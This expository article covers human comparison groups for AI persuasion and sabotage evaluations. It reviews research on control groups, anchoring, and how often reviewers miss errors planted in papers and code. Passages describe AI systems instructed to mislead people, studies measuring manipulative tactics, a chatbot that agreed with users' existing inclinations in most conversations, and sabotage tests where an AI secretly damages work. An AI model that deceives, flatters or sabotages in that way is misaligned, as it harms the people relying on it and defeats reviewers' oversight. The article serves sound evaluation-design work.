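# Human baselines for how often people are misled without AI

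## Why does a test of whether AI misleads people need a comparison without AI?

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions. AI developers and academic researchers run these tests because a persuasive system could lead people into bad decisions, either because a fraudster is using it or because something went wrong in its training. When the test has right and wrong answers, the main result is often the share of participants who ended up wrong. But people also end up wrong on their own, after honest advice, and when other people mislead them, and psychologists were measuring how often this happens long before chatbots existed.

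In a hypothetical test, a hundred people each choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Before choosing, each person chats for a few minutes with an AI system instructed to argue for the wrong answer. Forty-five people choose the wrong answer.

If 45 of 100 people choose wrongly after talking to an AI, that number alone doesn't show whether the AI is dangerous. If 10 of them would have chosen wrongly without it, the AI added about 35 wrong choices. If 40 would have, it added about 5. If the question is so hard that 53 would have, people did better after talking to the AI, perhaps because its arguments were poor enough to reveal that its answer was wrong. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions that were meant to be difficult, and 90 students who answered them without an adviser got 53%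 wrong. The share of wrong answers ranged from 12% on the easiest question to 81% on the hardest.

The share of decisions that people get wrong with no adviser or persuader is the *unaided error rate*. The quantity of interest in the invented test is the *excess error*, in percentage points:

excess error = error rate under the attempt to mislead − error rate in a stated comparison group

With 30 errors per hundred in the comparison group, the excess error is 45 − 30 = 15 points.

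### Wrong, misled and deceived

An error is a wrong answer or decision, whatever the cause. A person is *misled* when someone else's communication caused the error. All 45 people in the invented test made an error, but the test cannot show which of them the AI misled. It records the same result for a participant who believed the wrong answer from the start and ignored the chat as for one whom the AI persuaded.

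Deception is narrower than misleading because it requires intent. The dictionary meaning, causing someone to believe what is false, would cover a white object that looks red in a certain light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers therefore restrict the word to intentionally causing a belief that one knows or thinks is false, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Some philosophers allow for accidental deception, but the stricter usage is more useful for reading experiments. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi mistakenly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. On the stricter usage, Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him, because she believed what she told him. An AI system can also give honest but wrong advice without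 being instructed to mislead anyone.

A speaker can deceive someone by picking true statements that suggest something false, so a researcher who counts the falsehoods in a transcript may miss much of the deception. An attempt to deceive does not count as deception if nobody believes it. Experimenters can mostly leave aside whether an AI system can intend anything, since they write the instruction to argue for the wrong answer themselves. The *persuader* is whoever receives such an instruction, person or AI, and the term also covers a persuader whose assigned answer is the right one.

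### Control groups and random assignment

Doctors ran into the same problem when judging treatments. Many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor who counts only recoveries will credit the medicine with some that would have happened anyway. *Why treatment comparisons are essential*, an essay on the James Lind Library's website about the history of testing treatments, illustrates this with an old joke that flu lasts a week if you leave it to nature and seven days if you see a doctor.

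The usual solution is a *control group*. *Estimating unwanted effects with a control group*, a textbook chapter on testing therapies and teaching programmes, describes it as a group that does everything the treated group does except receive the treatment. In the invented test, the treatment is the conversation with the AI, so a control group would answer the same question for the same pay, with nobody arguing for the wrong answer.

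Comparing people who use AI with people who don't works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. The James Lind Library's *The need to compare like-with-like in treatment comparisons* recounts how the 18th-century surgeon William Cheselden made this point about death rates after bladder-stone operations. Surgeons comparing their rates had to allow for their patients' ages, because older patients were more likely to die. A persuasion test could go wrong in the same way if participants chose whether to chat with the AI. The people least sure of the answer might be the keenest to chat, and the chat group would then be likely to make more errors even if the AI had no effect.

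In *random assignment*, a coin toss or its computer equivalent decides whether each participant talks to the AI or joins the control group, so neither they nor the researchers choose. Age, schooling, stubbornness and prior knowledge then balance out on average, as do traits that nobody thought to measure. The groups in any one study can still differ by chance, and these differences tend to be larger when the groups are small. If each group has 100 people, and 45 make an error in one and 30 in the other, the difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about 2 points to about 28.

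Even with random assignment, the comparison can be biased if different kinds of people drop out of each group. If confident participants make fewer errors but quit because the AI irritates them, the error rate in the AI group rises even though the AI has misled no one. Medical researchers therefore try to follow up with every participant and compare the groups as they were originally assigned.

In many persuasion evaluations, people answer the same question before and after the conversation. This makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't replace the control group. Someone who spends five minutes on a problem may change their answer without a persuader, out of second thoughts or boredom. The textbook chapter calls simple before-and-after results "generally uninterpretable" for this sort of reason. If the control group also answers twice, researchers can estimate how many people would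 have changed their answers anyway.

Even a flawless control group shows only the AI's net effect on errors, not which people it misled. The 15 points of excess error in the invented test are the share of people who went from right to wrong because of the AI, minus the share who went from wrong to right because of it. If the AI's pushiness made 5 people suspicious enough to abandon a wrong answer they would otherwise have given, it must have misled 20 others for the total to reach 45 wrong answers.

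### What the evaluations measure

Some persuasion evaluations use questions with known answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment in which each question had two possible answers and the persuader was told which one to argue for, sometimes the correct one and sometimes not. The main measure was the *compliance rate*, the share of decisions that matched what the persuader argued for, whether or not the persuader caused the match. Quiz takers who worked alone were right about 70% of the time, so a persuader whom everybody ignored would have scored about 70% compliance when arguing for right answers and about 30% when arguing for wrong ones.

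Other evaluations measure opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. A participant whose rating moves 10 points has been persuaded, but there is no correct rating, so the change can't be scored as an error. Such results are only indirect evidence of whether AI can mislead people, because they measure how much it can change opinions.

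A team at Google DeepMind went on to actions. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked at choices about public policy, investments and food supplements. They recorded the *flip rate*, the share of people who cross from one side of a question to the other, here among those who began on the side opposite to the persuader's. They then offered participants the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The petitions and funds were inventions, which participants learned at the end.)

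The same team separated *efficacy* from *propensity*. The company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes efficacy as whether the AI succeeds in changing minds and propensity as how often it tries manipulative tactics. Researchers can measure propensity from transcripts alone by counting tactics, but they need a control group to measure efficacy because it concerns the AI's effect on people. They cannot infer efficacy from propensity, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's rate of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

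Sabotage evaluations test whether an AI system can secretly damage work or decisions it is meant to help with. When a person makes the final decision, the evaluator needs to know whether that person would have decided better, or noticed the fault, if the AI had not interfered.

### Four comparisons

A *baseline* is the rate of an outcome in a comparison group that the tested AI did not try to mislead. That group may still use AI in some harmless way. It helps to distinguish four kinds of comparison group, because each is used to answer a different question about the same 45 errors. The error counts below are invented.

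| Comparison group | Question it answers | Errors per 100 | Excess error when the AI's figure is 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | How many would have been wrong anyway? | 30 | 15 points |
| People with neutral or static material | What does the AI's persuasion add to reading something, or to chatting about something else? | 33 | 12 points |
| People with an honest adviser | How much worse do people decide than with ordinary, well-meant help? | 22 | 23 points |
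| People with a human deceiver | Does the AI mislead more people than a person with the same aim? | 38 | 7 points |

All four excess errors are correct. This test could be described as showing that "the AI raised errors by 23 points" or that "the AI raised errors by 7 points", so an excess error means little to readers who don't know the comparison group.

Experiments have used each kind of comparison group. Liu and colleagues assigned a fifth of their quiz takers to work alone. For neutral material, Hackenburg and colleagues had their control participants chat with ChatGPT-4o about a harmless, non-political topic, so that both groups spent time in conversation but only one was given an argument. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants static information cards to turn over, and called this the non-AI baseline. The researchers chose the cards to favour one option, so their results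 show what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading rather than to no reading at all.

Fewer of these studies use honest advisers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They were randomly assigned to discuss the choice first with an AI chatbot, with another participant or with no one, and nobody was told to deceive. The choice has no right answer, so the experiment gives no error rate, but it shows why a comparison with human advisers is useful. The chatbot endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Without the human figure, all of the chatbot's agreement could be mistaken for flattery specific to AI, when a good part of it is common in human advice too. The final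 donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Liu and colleagues also studied human deceivers. They paid some participants to act as persuaders and gave them a bonus when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### Two meanings of "human baseline"

In most AI testing, a human baseline is how well people do the AI's task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI comes to human abilities, recommends giving a broad sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI. In a persuasion evaluation, where the AI's task is to persuade, that baseline is how successful human persuaders are. But people are also the targets in these tests, so "human baseline" can equally mean how often they err or change their minds without the tested AI's influence.

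An experiment can have a control group but no human persuader to compare with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, has a table of seven experiments on AI influence with a column headed "human baseline", which refers to human persuaders. The entry is "None" for four of the seven, including a sabotage experiment with 108 participants in which the AI raised the error rate by 40 points. Here "None" means that no person attempted the same sabotage for comparison. A reader could easily take it to mean that the experiment had no control group, but a 40-point rise has to be measured against something.

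Hackenburg and colleagues used two kinds of baseline. A group that chatted about a neutral topic showed how far opinions drift without persuasion, while laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters showed how far human persuaders can push them. Neither baseline can replace the other. For example, if an AI leaves 45 people in a hundred wrong and a human deceiver leaves 46, the AI is no better at deceiving people than the human. But if only 10 would have been wrong without either, the AI has still misled at least 35.

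## How often do people judge wrongly when nobody is trying to mislead them?

How many people would be wrong without a persuader depends on the question and on who answers it. People who worked alone got 53% wrong in Jones and colleagues' experiment and about 30% wrong in Liu and colleagues'. Neither figure measures how error-prone people are in general, so an evaluator who uses an error rate from someone else's experiment is guessing at the rate for their own task and participants.

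### Error rates in a few tasks

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative when the sample contains too few tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. Working alone and without a time limit, they were off by 13.6 percentage points on average. With ten seconds per image, they were off by 15.3 points, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

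Whether a misestimate of that size counts as an error depends on the decision. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. An expert who estimates 60% when the truth is 45% still makes the right decision, but one who estimates 23% when the truth is 27% makes the wrong one. The same experts would therefore have a higher unaided error rate on samples near the cut-off than on samples far from it.

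Time pressure doesn't always make people less accurate. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments. In one, 60 people, mostly students, chose between a right and a wrong answer about the letters in a grid. The researchers' fitted statistical model implies that people chose wrongly about 41% of the time with no time limit and about 36% of the time with a one-second limit, a difference that chance could easily explain.

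In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an example of error in financial choice. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back after each draw. The first bet wins 50% of the time and the second 48%. Most people chose the second, which lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. An evaluator who counts errors without considering their consequences could make a trivial weakness look alarming.

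People are also poor judges of their own accuracy. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, participants gave a range they were 98% sure contained some quantity, and the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time. Participants' confidence is therefore a bad substitute for a control group. To find out how often people err when choosing from a long file or among pension plans, an evaluator has to test them on that file or those plans.

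### Anchoring

Some errors come from how a task presents its numbers, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The best-studied case is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they saw earlier.

In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65.

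The *anchoring index* expresses this pull as a single number:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

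The index measures how far apart two anchors pull people's estimates, not how much error they add. An anchor adds error only if it moves estimates further from the truth than they would have been without it, so measuring the error requires a third group that sees no anchor. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) used such a group and set its anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The group without an anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles for the length of the Mississippi. The median was 300 miles among people who had first considered whether the river was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had considered 2,000. The index is 0.62, a strong pull, but the river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made people more accurate.

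### How well the effect replicates

Many famous findings in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen of them with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest. It had a significant effect on all four of their anchoring questions in every sample. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual estimates vary. The averages, which the index uses in place of medians, come from the project's data.

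| Question | Low and high anchor | Average estimate after each | Index | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

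These results are less surprising than they look, because Klein and colleagues changed the procedure. They told people whether the answer was above or below the anchor instead of asking them. Someone told that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet has learned a true but unhelpful fact, and may reasonably assume that the actual height is near that number.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, is the largest summary of the research and combines 2,601 results. The average effect is about 0.83 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about four in five people who see a high anchor give a higher estimate than the average person who sees a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for unpublished failures, but it varies widely between studies. It is smaller or absent when the anchor is random, when it measures something else (a weight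 before a question about length, for instance), or when people only see it in passing.

In research on prices, anchoring on random numbers has not always replicated well. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people offered more for products when the last two digits of their social security number were high. Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to reproduce this and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

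Irrelevant numbers can sway experts too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises experiments by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards such numbers, including one they had produced themselves by throwing two dice. Röseler and colleagues cite similar findings for experts' estimates of house prices. The dice result is hard to reconcile with the weak effects of random numbers found elsewhere, so it is not safe to assume that any irrelevant number will sway a professional.

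The evidence on incentives is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, whereas Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis found smaller effects, or none, in studies that used incentives or tried to counter the bias. The simplest way to counter it is a warning. In *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment*, for example, some participants read that the experiment was about anchoring and that irrelevant information might affect them. The meta-analysis covers far more data than the 1974 experiment, but studies that pay or warn people may also differ from the rest in other ways. Evaluators can reasonably expect payment and warnings to reduce anchoring somewhat, but can't count on them to eliminate it.

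### Why it happens

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was *insufficient adjustment*, meaning that people start at the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. In a later version, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. A person who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible will stop at 25% when coming up from 10%, and at 45% when coming down from 65%. To support their explanation, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

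If people stop adjusting too soon, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 people in total. In one, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that served as the anchor and was half or twice the true length. The anchors had a large effect, but a time limit did not make it significantly larger. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

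This is good evidence against slow, one-way adjustment, but it has gaps. The river group with the time limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. In another experiment, the researchers excluded 52 people who missed a seven-second deadline, which may have made the groups less comparable. The theory also doesn't specify how long adjustment takes, so a defender could say it takes a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may adjust back and forth.

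The main rival theory is *selective recall*, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued that the comparison question brings to mind information that fits the anchor. Someone who considers whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles may think of how many states it crosses, and still have this in mind when they estimate its length. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that the anchor should add nothing if the estimation question would have brought the same information to mind anyway, and they found cases where it added nothing. But other researchers looked for selective recall in five experiments and found no evidence of it, and Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

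According to a third theory, *scale distortion*, an anchor changes how big other numbers seem. After thinking about 2,000 miles, 800 seems small, so people choose a larger number to express the same impression of length. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) put several comparisons with other numbers between the anchor and the estimate. These comparisons should have outweighed any distortion from the anchor, but anchoring still occurred.

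People may also treat the anchor as a hint, assuming that nobody would ask whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles if it were 50 miles long. This would explain why visibly random numbers have weak effects, and why Klein and colleagues found the strongest anchoring for the number of births, which few people know, and the weakest for the distance between two famous cities. However, when Chapman and Johnson asked people who had used their social security numbers as anchors, only about a third said they thought the numbers were informative, and the link between anchor and estimate was weaker in that third than in the rest. None of these theories explains all the results. The possibility that people read numbers as hints is the most troubling for an evaluator, because participants have good reason to think that a figure in their briefing is there for a purpose.

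### When the first number comes from an AI

Two weeks after making unaided estimates, the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a working model, not designed to mislead, that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' average error fell to 11.7 points without a time limit and 12.2 with one.

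The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average of their own earlier figure (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. In 67 of 560 judgments, the expert's estimate crossed the 25% cut-off to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The researchers attribute those 38 errors, about 7% of all judgments, to the AI.

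That attribution probably gives the AI too much credit, because no control group made the second round of estimates without the AI, and some experts would have crossed the cut-off by chance. The weight of 0.44 is probably also too high, because the AI's figure and the expert's second look both partly reflect the truth, so they would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI. The AI did have some influence, since experts also moved toward its figure when doing so made their estimates worse.

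AI systems can also be anchored. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested a decision model called Jev on trick questions whose intuitive answers are wrong, and Jev answered correctly in all 500 attempts. But changing an irrelevant number in a sentencing problem shifted Jev's recommended sentence in the same direction as those of the human professionals. If a participant and an AI adviser read the same briefing, one number in it could lead both to the same wrong answer, and the AI would appear to have persuaded the participant.

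### Numbers and wording in the briefing

In a hypothetical evaluation, participants judge whether a building project will cost more than £60,000. The AI group's briefing mentions another project that cost £90,000, while the control group's mentions one that cost £40,000. With an anchoring index of 0.36, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, those two figures alone would put the groups' median estimates £18,000 apart. Many people in the AI group could therefore reach the wrong answer before reading anything the AI wrote, and the evaluator would count their mistakes as excess error.

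Giving both groups the same briefing removes most of this problem, because the anchor then affects both error rates and largely cancels out when they are subtracted. The anchor can still distort the result, though. If the briefing alone leads 60 out of 100 people to the wrong answer, the AI can mislead only the other 40, so the excess error cannot be more than 40 percentage points however persuasive the AI is.

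The order of information also matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight numerical estimates and saw the anchor either before or after the relevant information. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull toward the anchor. The average score was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the anchor last. These scores don't measure total anchoring, because a person who ignores the anchor and guesses badly can also score 0.5. But the gap between the averages suggests that a briefing should put the facts of the case before any incidental figures. The size of the gap is less certain, because the paper reports it as 0.52 standard deviations while its averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8.

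Many persuasion evaluations ask for a choice between two answers, and anchoring may matter less in those. In Röseler and colleagues' letter-grid experiment, an anchor had no significant effect on how often people chose wrongly. Without a time limit, the fitted error rates were about 43% with an anchor and 41% without one. With a time limit, they were about 45% and 36%. The experiment had 60 participants instead of the planned 100, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

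Wording can shift two-choice answers by much more than that. In a 1941 survey that Klein and colleagues repeated, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The difference was significant in 35 of the 36 new samples. The order of two related questions had a smaller effect, significant in about a third of the samples, and background pictures of flags or banknotes had no effect. An evaluator who asks one group whether to "approve" a plan and another whether to "reject" it could therefore create a difference as large as the one the AI is supposed to cause.

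Participants can also anchor on their own answers, staying close to their first estimate. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, list this among the reasons people make too little use of advice. An evaluation that asks participants for an answer before they talk to the AI may therefore make it look less persuasive than it would be to someone who had not yet committed to an answer.

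## How many planted errors do human reviewers miss?

A sabotage evaluation may count how often reviewers accept flawed work, because a hidden flaw does little harm if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers also accept a lot of flawed work from people who meant no harm, so the baseline for such a test is how often they miss honest mistakes of similar seriousness.

Researchers measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a piece of work and counting how many each reviewer reports. Ordinary work is less useful for this because nobody has a complete list of its errors.

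### Journal peer review

Before publishing a paper, most scientific journals ask other researchers to look for faults in it. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper accepted by the BMJ, a medical journal, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997) reported in *Peer review* that nobody in this study found more than five and 16% found none. If the chance of spotting each weakness had been one in four for every reviewer, only about 10% would have found none (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), so some reviewers were probably much less thorough than others.

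One group of reviewers, who did not know they were in a study, did not perform significantly differently from the rest. Whether reviewers knew the authors' names or had to sign their reports did not matter either.

A larger trial gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes how 607 BMJ reviewers were sent three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of the major errors. The slight improvement may be partly due to weaker reviewers dropping out. The trial's first report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), shows that reviewers who quit after one paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared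 with 2.67 for those who continued.

After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-study package and the rest had no training. On the second paper, the untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-study group 3.14. On the third, about six months later, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and the number of comparisons. Even the trained reviewers missed more than 60% of the errors on average. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, concludes that emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

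The untrained reviewers found only about two of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it. A reviewer who has found one or two fatal flaws has little reason to keep looking. One participant in Godlee and colleagues' experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three such flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted.

A sabotage evaluation could therefore use either of two baselines from the same trial. The share of individual errors that reviewers miss, about 70%, is the better guide if a single flaw is enough to cause the harm. The share of reviewers who would let the work through, here 24%, is better if the work contains many flaws and finding one would be enough to get the work rejected.

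### Code review

Programmers also review each other's changes to software. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review a change that contained an ordinary bug and one of two security weaknesses. The bug was found by 52% of them. Both weaknesses came from failing to check what a user types in. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types database commands, and 65% of the 80 developers who were given it found it. The other was an unchecked quantity, which only 21% of the remaining 66 found. The researchers then told everyone who had missed a weakness that there was one, and asked them to look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection weakness, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked quantity.

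*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, tested what happens when reviewers know from the start what kind of problem to look for. The study gave 150 developers a 160-line code change with two weaknesses: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method attackers can break.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
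|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The checklists made no significant difference, even though both covered these two weaknesses. Simply telling reviewers to look for security problems cut the miss rate for the password leak from 97% to 54%. An evaluator who tells reviewers to watch for sabotage will therefore probably get a much lower miss rate than ordinary reviewing would. If only the reviewers of the AI's work get that warning, the evaluator will underestimate the excess error.

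### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to everything misses no errors, so miss rates mean little without the rate of *false alarms*, which is how often reviewers suspect sound work. The experiments above could not measure that rate for a whole paper or code change, because every reviewer received a flawed one. After training, for example, 92% of the self-study group and 84% of the workshop group in Schroter and colleagues' experiment recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the untrained group. The trained reviewers found more errors, but they may also have become more willing to reject papers in general.

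Some evidence suggests that reviewers who find more errors also raise more false alarms. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known weaknesses, none found all seven, and those who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more imaginary ones. But in *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, university students of English found more surface errors and wrongly flagged far fewer sound passages after a writing course than before it, though they were no better at spotting problems with a text as a whole.

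### Reviewing with AI, and reviewing AI's work

Many reviewers now work with an AI assistant, which changes what they find even when the assistant is honest. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 short programs. Most of the faults made the code harder to maintain but did not break it. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults, both when they worked alone and when they started from a ChatGPT review. The ChatGPT reviews had already found 42% on average.

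If the developers had found half of the faults ChatGPT missed, the total would have been about 71% (42 + 0.5 × 58). The faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, but the developers also concentrated on the lines it had commented on. An honest assistant can therefore make people more likely to miss the faults it overlooks. If an evaluator tests whether reviewers catch a flaw that an AI assistant deliberately leaves out of its review, a fair comparison group would be reviewers whose honest assistant overlooked the same flaw.

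People may also be better or worse at catching mistakes in AI-written work than in human work. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples and found that the defects in AI-written code differ systematically from those in human-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which AI-written code shared common mistakes with human code, and another that found ten bug patterns unlike human ones. This research does not test whether reviewers notice the defects, but it is a reason to treat miss rates for human-written code as only a rough guide to those for AI-written code. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study did face an AI's ordinary mistakes, and sometimes followed them.

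### When flaws are rare

Reviewers in these experiments always had something to find, but people in many real checking jobs almost never do. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

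Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They had people search pictures of objects, somewhat like the X-rays airport baggage screeners see, and say whether a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among other everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

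| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, false alarms became rarer as misses became more common. This suggests that people grew more reluctant to report a tool, and not that they became worse at recognising one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates the two possibilities:

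sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets that people find, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is how well people distinguish pictures with a tool from pictures without one. The criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting a tool. The average rates in the table give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. These values are approximate because there were very few false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and sensitivity did not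 change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results.

The prevalence effect does not always appear. Among Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could correct themselves, the differences in miss rate were not significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed most of the missed tools but had answered "no tool" too quickly. But the miss rate did rise from 4% to 10%, and with ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts hasty answering as the explanation only in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

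Evidence from professionals is also mixed. A large radiology study by Gur and colleagues in 2003 found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that this is because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their own participants took less than three seconds per picture. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites other experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed targets more often when they were rare.

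Feedback may explain some of the conflicting results. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count more things as members of the rare category. But feedback cannot explain all of the conflicting results, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a large effect.

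### Tests in which half the items are flawed

An evaluator who wants results quickly might make half the items in a test flawed, even if only 2% would be in practice. Fleck and Mitroff's figures show that such a test could underestimate misses and overestimate false alarms. Among 1,000 real items, 20 would be flawed. At the rates from the half-flawed test, reviewers would miss 2 of these and raise about 7 false alarms. At the rates for 2% prevalence, they would miss 6 and raise fewer than one false alarm.

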